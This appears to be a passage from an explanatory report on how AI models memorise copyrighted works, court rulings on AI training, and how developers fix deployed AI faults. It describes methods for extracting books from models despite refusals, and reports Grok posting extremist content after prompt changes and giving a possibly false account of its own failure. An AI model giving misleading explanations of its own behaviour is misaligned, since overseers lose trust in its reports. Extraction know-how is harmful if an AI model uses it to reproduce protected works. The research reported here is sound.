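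Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and found largely intact copies even in the output of systems whose developers had removed duplicates. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports far fewer exact matches from version 2.1 and attributes this to a change in how the software encodes prompts, so duplication isn't the only cause of copying.

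It isn't the only reason text models retain works either. Meta trained all the Llama models in the 2025 study on Books3, the collection of pirated books, but newer models generally retain more of particular books than older models of similar size, and larger models tend to retain more than smaller ones.

### How to measure memorisation in text

In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and work out how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. They don't need to generate thousands of answers, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They look up the probability of each correct token, given the correct text before it, and multiply:

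$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

Small differences per token make an enormous difference to the product:

| Average probability per token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | about 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 190 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.48 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 10 quadrillion |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, as in the third row. To check their method, they also tested Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained (last row). Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, even the most predictable passage had only about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. A probability of 0.1%, though low, is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

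Reproducing a short passage is much weaker evidence of memorisation than reproducing a long one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text from before and after its training ended. With 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the older passages but also about 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable English. With 50-token continuations, or about 37 words, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

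Requiring an exact match has the opposite problem of missing near copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), one Llama model continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word about 14% of the time. Counting versions with trivial differences raises that to at least 36%.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

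The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They picked half the books at random from Books3 and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, then calculated how much of the text fell within continuations above a given probability. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta:

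| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

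The study counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. By that measure, about 96% of Harry Potter was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with under 2% for most of the 200 books. Only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3 are extractable from the same model, but this average obscures the few books that the model retains almost completely.

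Given the first few words of Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near copy of the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. It could therefore reproduce the book in order, whereas a model could in principle retain every page in pieces without being able to do so. Lemley and Cooper describe a similar attempt with Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which produced an invented story. The story included the hero's name, which was not in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the book without retaining its text.

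A low extraction score doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised a text. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Cooper and colleagues later distinguished what a model has memorised from what anyone could realistically extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that the model had not been trained on. For 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, the model gave the correct wording a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage in the new book. Yet only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% counting near copies. The least probable of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. For another novel, *Killer Instinct*, the same comparison found essentially no memorisation.

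### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, a much stricter standard than 50 tokens. For the first Harry Potter book, the best runs gave:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the run (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 2.44 |
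| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue the book, while Gemini and Grok did not. The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they retained, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 also stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4%, which is still about 3,200 words, reflects a refusal at least as much as any lack of retention.

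Harry Potter was also a favourable choice. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised heavily, and most of their runs still recovered 10% or less. Of the eleven copyrighted books they tried, they recovered nearly all of two, Harry Potter and *1984*, both from Claude. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, which they had included as a check. The companies have since released newer models, and no comparable test of those models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

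*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine but rejects the percentages. The percentages include matches as short as five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, and the prompts may have supplied some of the wording. I find this argument persuasive, particularly because 24 of the study's 243 results classify 20–51% of a book as "memorised" without a continuous match longer than 20 words.

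Cooper also co-wrote all the other studies of books described here, so most of this evidence comes from one overlapping group. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases. Their findings are awkward for both sides, which is somewhat reassuring, but replication by an unconnected group would still be useful.

### Does a model contain copies?

AI companies have told courts that a model contains only "statistical correlations" and no copies of anyone's work, while authors have argued that it is a giant copying machine that stores their books. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, came close to the authors' view in 2022 when he said that Stable Diffusion compressed two billion images, totaling 100 terabytes, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes.

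The Harry Potter result is inconsistent with the companies' claim that models contain no copies. A prompt of a few words can't supply 300 pages, and even 50 tokens of an unseen novel are almost impossible to produce by chance, so the text must be in the parameters in some form. The companies are right that it isn't stored as ordinary, readable text. Lemley and Cooper explain that even the people who build a model generally can't point to the parameters that hold a particular text.

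*Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but almost none of its text could be recovered, which counts against the claim that a model is a compressed archive of its training set. Defenders of the claim can reply that extraction misses a lot, as the tests of *Beloved* show. Mostaque's own figures are stronger evidence against it, because fitting two billion images into 2 to 4 gigabytes leaves one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters. No compression method could keep every picture in that space.

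The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Lemley and Cooper quote a refinement of this comparison, that some parts of the JPEG are much sharper than others. On present evidence, the large models contain near-complete copies of a few famous books, passages from many others, and almost none of the wording of most books.

Courts have split on whether a model itself counts in law as a copy of works it was trained on. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German court found that it did, while an English court found that it did not in Getty v. Stability AI. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. The question matters greatly for open-weight models because, if Llama 3.1 70B is legally a copy of Harry Potter, everyone who downloads it makes another copy, even if they never ask it about the book.

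### What ordinary users encounter

In all these experiments, the experimenters were trying to extract a known work from a model. We know very little about how often people receive copied text by accident. Lemley and Cooper could identify only two studies that come close to measuring this, both in limited research settings.

Accidental copying of novels is probably rare, because few people start a request with 50 tokens from a book, and filters on commercial products block some copies. But these products have huge numbers of users. If a million people gave a model the same opening and the exact continuation had a probability of 0.1%, about 1,000 of them would receive it. Song lyrics are likely to be a bigger problem than novels because they are short, many websites repeat them, and a user can ask for the whole work in one request.

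Copying harms sales only if people use the copy instead of buying the original. Readers have no need to spend $120 extracting Harry Potter from Claude. The Gemini version cost less than most paperbacks, but it lacked nearly a quarter of the book, and pirated copies are easier to find. Accidental copying can cause a different harm, because a user may publish a passage without knowing that somebody else wrote it. The author may never find out, and the user could face a copyright claim.

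Neither the lost commissions nor the complaint about consent depends on memorisation. An image generator can replace an illustrator without retaining any of her pictures, and Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim* without Kadrey's consent, even though the model retained almost none of the book's text.

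## Court rulings and settlements over training data

In the United States, whether a developer may copy books and pictures for training without permission depends mostly on fair use. In June 2025, two trial judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases about text models. Both found that the training was fair use, but they disagreed sharply about why. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a search engine on a competitor's text. Courts in Munich and London have considered whether the trained model is itself a copy.

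### The four fair use factors

US copyright law tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. It helps the copier if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the work. Novels and songs get stronger protection than factual writing.
3. The amount copied, judged against what the purpose required.
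4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The copier has to justify the use, and judges weigh the factors together instead of counting them. In the Google Books case, an important precedent, an appeals court held in 2015 that Google's scanning of millions of whole books without permission was fair because people could only search the text and see short snippets, which did not replace the books. AI developers favor this case because Google copied entire books, but authors reply that its search tool didn't write new ones.

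The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three main US cases on AI training:

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (training copies) | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
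| Result | Fair use | Fair use on this record | Not fair use |

In all three, the side that won on purpose and market effect won the fair use question.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup considered each of Anthropic's uses of the copied books separately. He held that copying books to train its Claude models was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", and compared the models to a reader who studies other writers to write something different. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said it would be a different case if they had.

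Scanning the printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use. The company owned the paper copies, destroyed them after scanning and did not pass the scans to anyone else.

Anthropic had also kept millions of pirated books as a permanent, general-purpose library, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup held, however, that this was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought the books instead of pirating them. Buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier download, although it might reduce the damages. He ordered a trial over the pirated library.

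Under this ruling, a company can buy a second-hand paperback for a few dollars, scan it and train a model on it without asking the author. The ruling protects authors against piracy, but many of them also want companies to need their consent for training.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. But he considered market effect the most important factor, and thought Alsup had brushed it aside by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

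Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- **The model reproduces the book.** Llama could not produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Later extraction tests on *Sandman Slim* are consistent with this.
- **The author loses a fee for licensing the book as training data.** Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. A missing fee is a loss only if the developer had to pay one, which is what the court is trying to decide.
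- **The model floods the market with competing books.** Chhabria called this market dilution and thought it a potentially winning argument, but the authors had barely raised it and had no useful evidence for it.

A model can cause market dilution without copying any sentences in its output. If a model lets people publish thousands of romance novels a week, a new romance novelist may struggle to find readers. Chhabria thought AI-written books would probably have little effect on sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

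Critics of this theory can argue that copyright protects authors from copies of their work and has never protected them from competition by different books, a view reflected in Alsup's ruling. Chhabria answers that no earlier copier could use a book to produce so many competitors with so little time and creativity. The difference is real, but the theory would extend copyright further than courts usually have.

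It would also be hard to prove, because authors would need to show that training on copyrighted books made the flood worse, and they can't show that with the studies of freelancers and illustrators.

Chhabria ruled for Meta because the record was weak. He stressed that the decision affected only the thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

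National Law Review describes both judges as seriously concerned about piracy, but they also treated it differently. Alsup judged the pirated library separately from the training, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, so the piracy did not defeat Meta's defence. Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had also distributed books through its file-sharing software, which can upload pieces of a file to other people. The case was still in pleading and discovery a year later, according to National Law Review.

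### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are free for anyone to use, but Ross trained the software partly on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its research service, Westlaw.

A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Users of Ross's product never saw the headnotes.

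In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, declined to decide fair use without a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025, in a new opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found that the question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

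Bibas also accepted the licensing argument that Chhabria later rejected. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Bibas held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools.

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

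The first question was whether copyright protected the headnotes, because editors generally follow the court's own language. Montgomery-Reeves held that it did. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her reasoning that the editors' choices about which point to cover and how much background to include showed the minimal "creative spark" that the law requires.

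She assessed fair use by what the finished product did, and called Ross's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative at best". Its purpose was very similar to Westlaw's. Training was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", but it still served a competing research platform. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms switched.

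### What the Ross ruling means for generative AI

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's product "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had also told the court that the dispute differed from other AI training cases, according to *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* (Hughes, 2025). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect parties in other AI cases to test how far the reasoning extends.

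A generative model produces new text or pictures, which could help its developer by making its use of the originals look more transformative than Ross's. But its output can also compete with the originals, which could help the copyright holders. The court looked past the training to the finished product, and that approach could apply to any kind of AI. Under it, a song generator trained on songs seems easier to challenge than a general chatbot trained on novels, since most people who use a chatbot aren't looking for a novel.

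The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Many of the largest cases against generative AI developers are in California and New York, where judges can rule differently.

Five months earlier, in April, the same appeals court had ruled for a copier when it upheld a judge's refusal to issue an injunction against UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes. It found the site's use of copyrighted technical standards transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, cautioned that applying this precedent to AI might not be as easy as the companies wanted. Ross's lawyer argued at the June hearing that the UpCodes ruling required the judges to reverse Bibas's decision (transcript, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2026), but they did not reverse it.

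### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling on the pirated library left Anthropic facing a trial with potential damages of up to about $72 billion. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, and the final list contained 482,460 works. At the usual minimum of $750 a work, the damages would have been about $362 million. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work.

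Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) contains these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Works on the list | 482,460 |
| Works claimed by 16 April 2026 | 440,490 (91.3%) |
| Valid, timely requests to opt out | 350, covering 1,802 works |
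| Objections or comments | 54 |
| Lawyers' fees requested | $187.5 million, reduced from $300 million |
| Lawyers' fees awarded | $101.6 million |

After fees, expenses and small awards to the lead plaintiffs, about $1.38 billion remains, not counting interest. If all of it is divided equally among the works claimed by April, the payment would be about $3,100 per work. An author who splits the payment equally with a publisher would receive about $1,560.

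Many objectors wanted more money. Martínez-Olguín replied that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that even a win could have led to years of appeals. Other objectors asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models, credit in Claude's answers or a licensing scheme, all of which she considered outside the settlement's scope.

A third group, including several Italian publishers, wanted to add books to the list. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Alsup had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including duplicates, and the number of books on the list is about 7% of that total. Owners of unlisted books can still sue. But US law generally doesn't allow fixed damages for works registered too late, so a lawsuit over one unregistered book would rarely be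 worth its cost.

Class members had 30 days to appeal, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that an appeal would delay the payments until a court resolved it. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027.

The settlement establishes very little about training. Anthropic paid to end claims over past downloading and copying, and did not buy a licence. Authors gave up claims about past inputs to Anthropic's models, but kept any claims about the models' output or about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, unless the law requires it to keep them as evidence. Anthropic also stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any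 commercially released model.

The $3,000 figure reflects the risk of statutory damages for piracy, so it is not a market price for training on a book. Because the settlement ended the case, Alsup's view of training is still a trial judge's opinion, which other judges can reject.

### Does the model hold a copy?

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced lyrics that closely matched the originals in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to write.

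The court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and too closely matched for coincidence, so they had to be present in the model's parameters. This counted as a copy even though nobody could read them there. German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the analysis of works by computer to extract information. The judges held that this exception did not cover a model that retained the lyrics themselves. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

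A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith then had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that had been imported into the country. She held that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over imitations of its watermark in some early output. In December 2025 it got permission to appeal on the copyright question.

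The two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed that a model could reproduce nine songs, while the London judge relied on evidence that the model did not store Getty's pictures. Experiments have also found that a single model can retain almost all of one book and hardly any of another. A court could reasonably find that a model contains a copy of a famous song but not of an obscure photograph.

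Neither ruling settles whether training is lawful when the model retains none of the works it was trained on. The Munich court objected to retention. In the London case, Getty had withdrawn its claim about training, so Stability AI's win doesn't mean its training was legal there.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, could settle some of these questions for all member states. In April 2025 a Hungarian court sent it a dispute between Like Company, a news publisher, and Google. A user had asked Google's chatbot to summarise one of the publisher's online articles, about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the reply included details from the article.

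The Hungarian court asked four questions:

1. Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public when its reply is partly identical to the article?
2. Does training a chatbot on the article reproduce it?
3. If so, does the EU exception for text and data mining allow this?
4. Is the chatbot's provider responsible when a user's request leads it to reproduce all or part of the article?

The second and third questions concern training directly, unlike the London ruling. German courts would also have to follow the Court of Justice's answers, which could confirm or undermine the reasoning in GEMA's case. The court had not answered by the end of 2025.

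### OpenAI, Midjourney and the music companies

Three other groups of US cases had produced no fair use ruling by the end of 2025. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Ross ruling was the first from an appeals court, so none of the three groups had led to an appeals ruling by the end of September 2026.

In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of cases that authors, the New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In October 2025 he allowed the authors to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's output, including its outline for a sequel in the *Game of Thrones* series. In January 2026 he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat records, which could help show how often ordinary users receive copied text.

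Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints include generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions, which give the studios evidence about output that the Bartz plaintiffs lacked. The studios also don't need to find near copies of particular film frames, because copyright can protect a character. Midjourney says its training was fair use.

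The big record companies sued two song generators, Suno and Udio, in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The deals included licences for new products but set no precedent on training. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the end of 2025. Music publishers were also suing Anthropic over song lyrics, in a case that began in 2023.

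### How each side reads the rulings

AI companies argue that their use of protected works is fair because their models turn them into something new. They can point out that both judges who ruled on generative models in June 2025 found the training fair, and that Anthropic's settlement was over piracy rather than training. They also warn about the consequences of losing. Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit that the ruling against his client called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution".

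Copyright owners emphasise Chhabria's remarks on market dilution and the result in Ross. Madigan (2026) does so for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* calls the deal a landmark. The guild also has an interest, since it represents writers, and it supplied contact details to help find class members.

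Authors Alliance, a non-profit for writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote that states a legal rule accurately may leave little room for different wording.

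The companies have the better reading of what the judges in Bartz and Kadrey decided about training, but their position is less secure than two wins suggest, because Judge Chhabria explained in Kadrey how better-prepared authors might beat them. Copyright owners can cite the only appeals ruling, but it concerned a company that used a competitor's text to build a substitute for that competitor's product. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot can plausibly argue that it did something different, though a company that trains on songs in order to sell songs would find that much harder to argue.

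## How developers correct a deployed model

A company can often correct a faulty AI product within days, while lawsuits over training data take years. Remediation is anything a developer or deployer does to stop, undo or compensate for a harm after it comes to light. The quickest remedies change the product around the model, such as by switching off a feature or blocking certain searches. Changing the trained model takes much longer. Labelling a model's output or paying for its training material doesn't change what the model produces.

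### Suspending a feature

In late 2024, newer iPhones began to combine several notifications from the same app into a one-sentence AI summary. When the notifications came from a news app, the summary seemed to come from the news organisation. That December, one summary of BBC notifications contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself.

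According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the BBC complained to Apple in December and heard nothing until January, when Apple promised an update to clarify that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this did not go far enough. A label would still have left the false headline on the screen. After the feature also produced a bad summary of a Washington Post story, Apple turned it off for all news and entertainment apps.

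Suspending a feature reliably stops the error, but users also lose whatever the feature did well, so companies seldom keep it suspended for long. Apple delivered its suspension in a software update, and phones without the update presumably kept producing summaries.

Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple said it had improved the summaries, put them in italics and added a notice that AI had written them. People who turned them on saw a warning in red that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The full release of iOS 26 also included the summaries. Apple does not seem to have published error rates for the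 old and new versions, so it is hard to tell how much the summaries improved and how much Apple relied on the warning.

Fixing the false headlines would not necessarily fix other faults in the same model. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) used 200 generated news stories to test the model that runs on Apple's devices. The model's summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was white, 64% if Black and over 80% if Hispanic or Asian. In 70,000 short scenarios where a pronoun could refer to more than one worker, the model picked one of them 77% of the time, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype. About half of the summaries of these scenarios therefore contained a stereotyped guess.

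### Blocking queries and outputs

A company can also leave a feature running but block it for certain requests. Software checks the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Engineers can add such a block within hours, but it doesn't change the model, so a reworded request may still produce the bad answer.

Google has repeatedly corrected AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It released them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within a couple of weeks people were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google pointed out that almost nobody had previously asked how many rocks to eat. One of the few pages on the subject was satire, which a geological software company had republished on its website. The glue advice came from sarcastic posts on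 discussion forums. In both cases the error came from the source, which the model summarised fairly faithfully.

Google made more than a dozen changes to its AI Overviews. It stopped showing overviews for questions that its software classified as nonsensical, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and restricted the kinds of search that triggered an overview, with extra limits for health. It also reported that overviews broke its content policies in fewer than one in seven million unique queries. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure does not measure how often overviews were inaccurate.

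Outside data suggest the limits took effect. BrightEdge, which sells search-optimisation software, found that the share of searches with an overview fell from 11% to 7% in June 2024. Citations of the forum site Reddit fell by 86% and those of the question-and-answer site Quora by more than 99%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. But searches containing "symptoms of" became more likely to produce an overview that month, and BrightEdge did not measure whether the remaining answers were accurate.

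The limits of blocking became clearer in January 2026, when Google removed the overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests after the Guardian investigated its health answers. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that the British Liver Trust could still get the same information by searching for "lft reference range". According to Storyboard18, similar searches produced no overviews several hours after the Guardian reported this, but Google still offered to answer the question in AI Mode, its chatbot version of search.

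Google did not accept that all the answers were wrong. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) said the company's clinicians had found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate". The complaint was about missing context, though the individual numbers may have been accurate. Google also says its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the company plays these warnings down.

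Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) provide the best evidence on what Google's limits achieve. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 7.5% of those about politics and 26.6% of those about health, though only 278 searches concerned health. Google was evidently more cautious about politics than about health.

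Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages Google cited for it. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted the claim or each other for 4.1% of all claims and did not address the claim for another 7.0%. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 11.0% is not an error rate either. Topics with fewer overviews did not have a significantly lower share of unsupported claims. Blocking by topic therefore reduces how many people see the summaries, but there is no sign that it improves those that still appear.

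Some of the 2024 limits may also have weakened. In Xu and colleagues' data, Facebook and Instagram were among the five sites that overviews cited most, at nearly 4% of citations each. Google had promised to limit user-generated content only where it could mislead people, so these citations don't prove that it broke the promise.

### Changing the system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user's own request. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model and can alter every conversation within minutes, so an edit can easily correct a chatbot or break it.

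On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for a fault in February.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that whoever made the May change had bypassed an existing review process.

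Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July that restored old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* explains that the update led Grok to draw on users' existing posts, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's public replies. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

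The safeguards from May were mainly meant to stop an employee from secretly editing the prompt, but the July instructions came from another part of the software. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders check only the published text. Round-the-clock monitoring should have worked whatever the cause, yet the posts continued for most of a day.

Explanations of the failure also differed. On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could fit xAI's account, since a model told to echo users is easier to manipulate. PolitiFact reports that Grok had posted an explanation the evening before that attributed the failure to "an earlier model iteration". A chatbot's explanation of its own fault can be as false as any of its other output, so it shouldn't count as an admission by the company.

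Restoring a good prompt ended both episodes quickly. But the model could still produce the same material if someone gave it similar instructions.

### Rewriting users' prompts

Software can also change the user's request before it reaches the model. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied to prompts that did not specify race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked.

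Users soon worked out that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, asked for a person holding a sign and ended his prompt at "that says". DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The software had apparently added the word to the end of the prompt, and the model drew it as the sign's text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022).

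Most audits use a baseline other than the world population. Compared with the US workforce, the corrected pictures might be skewed in the opposite direction even if OpenAI's software worked as intended.

OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after it applied the technique to DALL-E 2. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. In an audit published the next year, Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 still produced fewer images of women than either version of Stable Diffusion they tested. The technique may not have been triggered by many of their prompts, or OpenAI may have changed it.

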